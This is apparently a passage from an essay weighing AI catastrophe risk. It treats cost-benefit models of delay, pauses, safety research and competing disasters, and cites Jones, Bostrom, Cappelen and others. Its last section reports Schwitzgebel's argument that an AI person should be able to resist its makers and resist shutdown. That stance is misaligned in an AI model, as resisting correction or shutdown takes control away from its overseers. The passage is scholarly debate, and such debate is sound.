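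| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Deaths caused by the delay | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.78 | 78% |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.078 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.0078 | 0.78% |

Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion research budget breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. In the top row, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by about 500 times as much to break even. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore consistently support the budget and oppose the delay.

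Other ways of counting make the delay look better. Most people who die in a given year are old. If each of them would have gained only ten more years, while the average person alive has 40 left, the reduction needed in the top row falls to about 0.19 points. If we also count 10¹⁴ future people, it falls to less than 1 in a million. Either way, the delay lowers the risk only if people use the time well. If nobody learns anything about safety during a year of delay, lives are lost without any reduction in risk.

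### How much risk growth is worth

AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, asks how much danger that would justify. In his simple model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Let *g* be the growth, *δ* the risk, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of use gains *g* and loses *δ* × *v*, so people should stop when

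*v* = *g*/*δ*.

With these figures, the right-hand side is 10. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose by dying.

How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with *γ*. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. If *γ* is 1, wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption and *v* = 6 + ln *c*. Then *v* reaches 10 when people are about 55 times richer, after 40 years of using AI, by which time the total extinction risk is 33%. If *γ* is 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If *γ* is 3, the acceptable total is 2%.

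If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is already below 6, so even the most daring of these people shouldn't use AI at all. Jones says that the 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The model is useful for showing how much the answer depends on those numbers, but not for choosing a date to stop.

In a second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. If they survive, annual growth rises from 2% to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

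| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Wellbeing has an upper limit whenever *γ* is above 1. When *γ* is 1.01, that limit is far above today's level, but when it is 2 or 3, people are already close to the limit, so even infinite wealth can't compensate for a large chance of death. Longer lives can, because the gain and the loss are both years of life. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and people die at a rate of 1% a year, so the expected future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves an expected 50, the same as before, so longer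 lives alone justify a risk of about 25%, and growth raises the acceptable risk further.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With a much lower discount rate and *γ* at 2, the acceptable risk in the infinite-consumption case falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI lengthens them. This increase comes largely from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. Jones also compares adopting AI with never adopting it. A society that waited twenty years for a safer system could still have the longer lives, so a high acceptable risk is not an argument against waiting.

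It also isn't an argument against safety research. A patient who would accept a 25% risk of dying in an operation would still want the surgeon to reduce it to 24%. Jones leaves safety spending out of these models and says it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be lowered further. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds safety progress during a pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

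Growiec and Prettner are more cautious than Jones. At the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, a planner may prefer to give up transformative AI altogether if nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction. In Jones's figures, by contrast, people with a *γ* of 3 accept a 1% risk for faster growth alone. An optimist who shares Jones's assumptions should therefore use AI and pay for research to make it safer.

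People will also disagree about the gamble because their circumstances differ. Extra consumption matters more to poor people, so Jones expects them to accept more risk for it than rich people would. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. If they do, they would be risking the lives of people who would have refused the gamble.

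### Waiting for a safer operation

Bostrom compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give them more years on average than never launching it, as long as the risk *x* that the launch kills everyone is below 97%, since (1 − *x*) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

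These limits, like Jones's, compare now with never. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work lowers the risk every year. Let *P* be the present risk, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it, *m*₀ the death rate before launch and *m*₁ the death rate afterwards. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by *rP*. It also means that some people die who would have lived to benefit from a successful launch, a loss of *m*₀(1 − *P*), though everyone gets a little ordinary life in the meantime, worth *m*₁. People should launch when the gain equals the net loss, which happens at

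*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom assumes annual death rates of 1/40 before superintelligence is launched and 1/1,400 after. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year (*r* = 0.105), the launch should come once that risk falls to 19%. So a society that starts at 20% waits only eight months, according to the tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

The assumed death rate makes waiting look too expensive. A constant rate of 1/40 gives people 40 years on average, but it implies that 2.5% of them die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only 0.78% of the population a year, because most people are young and will die much later. For short waits, using the actual rate lowers the acceptable risk by about two-thirds:

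| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at this risk (Bostrom's death rate) | Launch at this risk (actual death rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Even with the correction, someone who starts at a 1% risk should wait only if safety work would remove more than about half of the risk in a year. The best wait also depends on how much people value later years. For a society that starts at a 20% risk and cuts it by 10% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately.

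Bostrom expects the most useful time to pause to be just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like, and might make rapid progress for a few months. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. When he adds tests that reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan becomes a rule instead of a fixed date, such as launching if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The rule helps only if the people in charge are willing to follow it when the system fails.

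People now alive also have conflicting interests. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and are less able to wait.

A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the calculation had almost no relevance to policy but that people would quote it in favour of acceleration. The reply was that concern for existing people, on which the calculation is based, may be one part of a more plausible view. The result should be treated that way, as one consideration among others. Bostrom's 2003 essay, which counted everyone who might ever live, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about delay.

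### Waiting to learn

A delay can also be worthwhile because of what people learn during it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). By Jones's summary, they find that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are partly irreversible.

Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 500. The expected value of adopting it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. If we could wait a year and learn for certain whether the system was good, we would adopt it only if it was. Even if the delay reduced a good system's value to 95, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. Now suppose we could switch off a bad system after losing only 20. Adopting it immediately would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is more than waiting would be worth. The chance of a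 bad system is 10% in both cases, so whether we should wait depends here on how much of the harm we could prevent after adopting it.

Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, but the argument for waiting also assumes that people will learn more while they wait. Lashkari notes that people decide whether to adopt AI while they are still learning about its dangers. If they learn mainly by using it, they may learn little under a complete ban, and limited use where failures are easy to contain may be better.

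Leaders of AI companies now discuss this choice publicly. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström criticized Bostrom's paper on timing and a paper by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

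Both companies therefore made a firm promise about inspection, which requires them to spend some money and give up some privacy but need not delay them much. It is harder for them to promise to slow down when their rivals may continue.

### The climber and the chalk

So far, safety measures have either lowered the risk or done nothing. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that they could make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has the same form:

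1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone the failure while AI keeps improving.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.
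5. So we shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later.

This problem can remain even for people who accept the insurance argument, who will reject the opening premise because they think AI will probably turn out well. Suppose that without safety work there is a 5% chance of a failure that does 10 units of harm. With safety work, the chance falls to 1%, but the failure comes later and does 100 units. The expected harm doubles from 0.5 to 1. Safety work lowers expected harm only if it reduces the probability of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage.

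Cappelen and colleagues call people who expect this to happen optimists, and doubt that they are right. Safety depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can become. It also requires increasing precision, whereas powerful systems can do damage almost at random. Even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, safety may briefly fall behind, and the more powerful AI is by then, the more harm the lapse would do.

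These are reasons to expect some risk every year, but they don't make failure certain. If the risk were 1% this year and halved every year afterwards, it would never reach zero, yet the total risk over all time would be only about 2%. The climbing example can't show whether the yearly risk from AI can fall that quickly.

Another reply is that we could limit the damage from an AI disaster. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can help, especially if the same measure also makes a disaster less likely. They doubt that it would do much against a final disaster, because widespread damage is harder to undo than to cause and some losses are permanent.

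A third reply is that total harm matters more than the size of the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack to succeed will kill fifteen times as many people, but we should clearly still save it because fewer people will die in total. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village. But they answer that AI disasters may not be independent like these attacks, because a small one might lead people to prevent a larger one. If AI seems safe, it may also attract more money, which would make the larger disaster happen sooner.

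Their reasoning is strongest while failures are still survivable. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, did limited damage and taught investigators a lot about how agents behave together. Once a system could kill everyone, a later failure could hardly kill more people, so preventing the first would be worthwhile even if AI kept improving. Cappelen and colleagues recognize this limit in the climber's case, though they add that an AI might do worse things than kill us.

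Their argument also doesn't support doing nothing. If safety work is a problem because it lets AI become more powerful before it fails, the solution is to keep AI from becoming that powerful. They mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. Anyone persuaded by the argument should therefore prefer restriction, which has the larger premium, to research that makes continued progress feel safe.

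### Other ways to make things worse

A developer may respond to better safety methods by taking more chances. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival will accept larger gambles than is good for humanity. Suppose a company will launch a system once it thinks the risk is below 5%. If the risk is 8%, it waits. If a new technique halves the risk to 4%, it launches, and the world faces a 4% risk this year instead of none. The technique would still help if the company would have launched anyway.

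Safety research can also speed up AI progress directly. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Cappelen and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's warning that safety and general capabilities are often hard to disentangle. A project might lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points but bring superintelligence forward by a year. If other work would have lowered the risk by 0.2 points during that year, the project increases the risk overall. However, anyone who counts deaths during a delay as a reason against it must also count the lives saved by an earlier arrival as a benefit. Faster progress is therefore a bigger drawback for people who want more time than for people who think delay does great harm.

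Pausing AI development has dangers too, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. Development might continue secretly or move to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

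Several items on the list concern concentration of power. If governments exempt national security from a pause, AI development may move into the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater danger that a small group uses AI to seize control. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require extensive surveillance, which a government could keep for other purposes and which could help a few people take control.

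Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he notes that a campaign for a pause might do some good even if it fails, for example by increasing funding for safety research. The list shows that anyone estimating a pause's benefits has to subtract the risks it adds, as with any safety method, though it doesn't show that a pause would be harmful. There is more to subtract for a pause than for a research grant, because a pause affects far more of the economy and the state.

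### Present harms

Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention from the harm AI does now, through misinformation, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
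- Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

The second premise is that if discussing existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing present harms. The conclusion is that it does distract from them.

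The weak point is the claim that discussion of existential risk causes these things. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the talk caused the increase. They think it more likely that the success of ChatGPT attracted the money, and that rapid progress then made people more worried. Even if the worry brought in money, some of that money could pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics and campaigners without their financial interests have signed the same warnings.

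The complaint could still be justified in particular cases. A legislature has limited time, and if it spends a month on superintelligence, it can't spend that month on privacy. The lost time should be counted as part of the premium, along with the money. To show that it is too much to give up, critics would need to compare what the legislature would otherwise have achieved with the reduction in risk. Some measures help with both kinds of problem. For example, an investigator who can examine a company's models may find bias as well as signs of deception.

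### Several catastrophes at once

Spending on AI safety also leaves less money for protection against pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society facing several catastrophes can't evaluate protection against each one separately. A programme may pass a cost-benefit test on its own but fail once the society is also paying for others.

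In Jones's measure, with *γ* at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, wellbeing at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*. Suppose there are five dangers, each with a 2% chance of killing everyone, and at most one can occur. Eliminating each danger would permanently reduce consumption by a tenth of today's level.

| Dangers eliminated | Consumption | Wellbeing if alive | Chance of survival | Expected wellbeing |
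|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.000 | 90% | 5.400 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.889 | 92% | 5.418 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.750 | 94% | 5.405 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5.571 | 96% | 5.349 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.000 | 100% | 5.000 |

Each of the five programmes is worth buying on its own, but buying all five is worse than buying none, because each payment makes people poorer and so makes the next one hurt more. In this case the society should eliminate one danger and live with the other four, even though all five programmes are equally good.

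Proposals to spend several per cent of national income on AI safety face a serious problem, because advocates of protection against other disasters can make the same case for a similar share. The problem hardly affects a $10 billion programme, which is too small to make anyone noticeably poorer. A superintelligence that people can trust might also reduce the other dangers, which would strengthen the case for AI safety.

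### The interests of the AI

All these calculations count only human interests. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that safety could wrong the AI. He calls a system safe if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A person, in his sense, is anything with moral standing similar to a human's, perhaps because it is conscious and can suffer. His argument is short:

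1. An AI that is safe and aligned is unable to turn against the values its makers gave it or to resist people who oppress it.
2. Anything whose moral standing is like a human's, including an AI, ought to have both abilities.
3. So developers shouldn't make such an AI safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is intelligent, affectionate and completely devoted to the girl she serves. Klara is happy, and nobody suffers because of her. He still considers her creation an atrocity, because her makers built a person who can't value herself as an equal. A self-respecting soldier might die to save a child but wouldn't die to save the child's left hand, whereas a perfectly safe AI would sacrifice itself for either.

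Schwitzgebel admits that a classical utilitarian, who cares only about pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure. But if self-respect matters in itself, the objection applies to properties that safety researchers try to produce. Carlsmith's preferred AI, for instance, never resists being shut down, whereas Schwitzgebel thinks an AI person should resist if people treat it badly enough.

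He acknowledges the danger to humans and allows an exception if creating one safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity. It is unclear whether a 1% risk would qualify, particularly if other measures could reduce it. He also suggests avoiding the conflict by building safe and aligned AI only if it lacks humanlike moral standing. Ordinary safety research could then continue on systems that are plainly not persons.

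But nobody may be able to tell which systems are persons. Schwitzgebel thinks even a century is an optimistic estimate for settling what gives something moral standing and how to detect it. Until then, he recommends not designing AI to be safe and aligned unless we know that it lacks humanlike standing. He doesn't want developers to build dangerous systems instead, so his advice amounts to not building advanced AI whose standing is uncertain. People would go without its benefits for as long as the uncertainty lasts.
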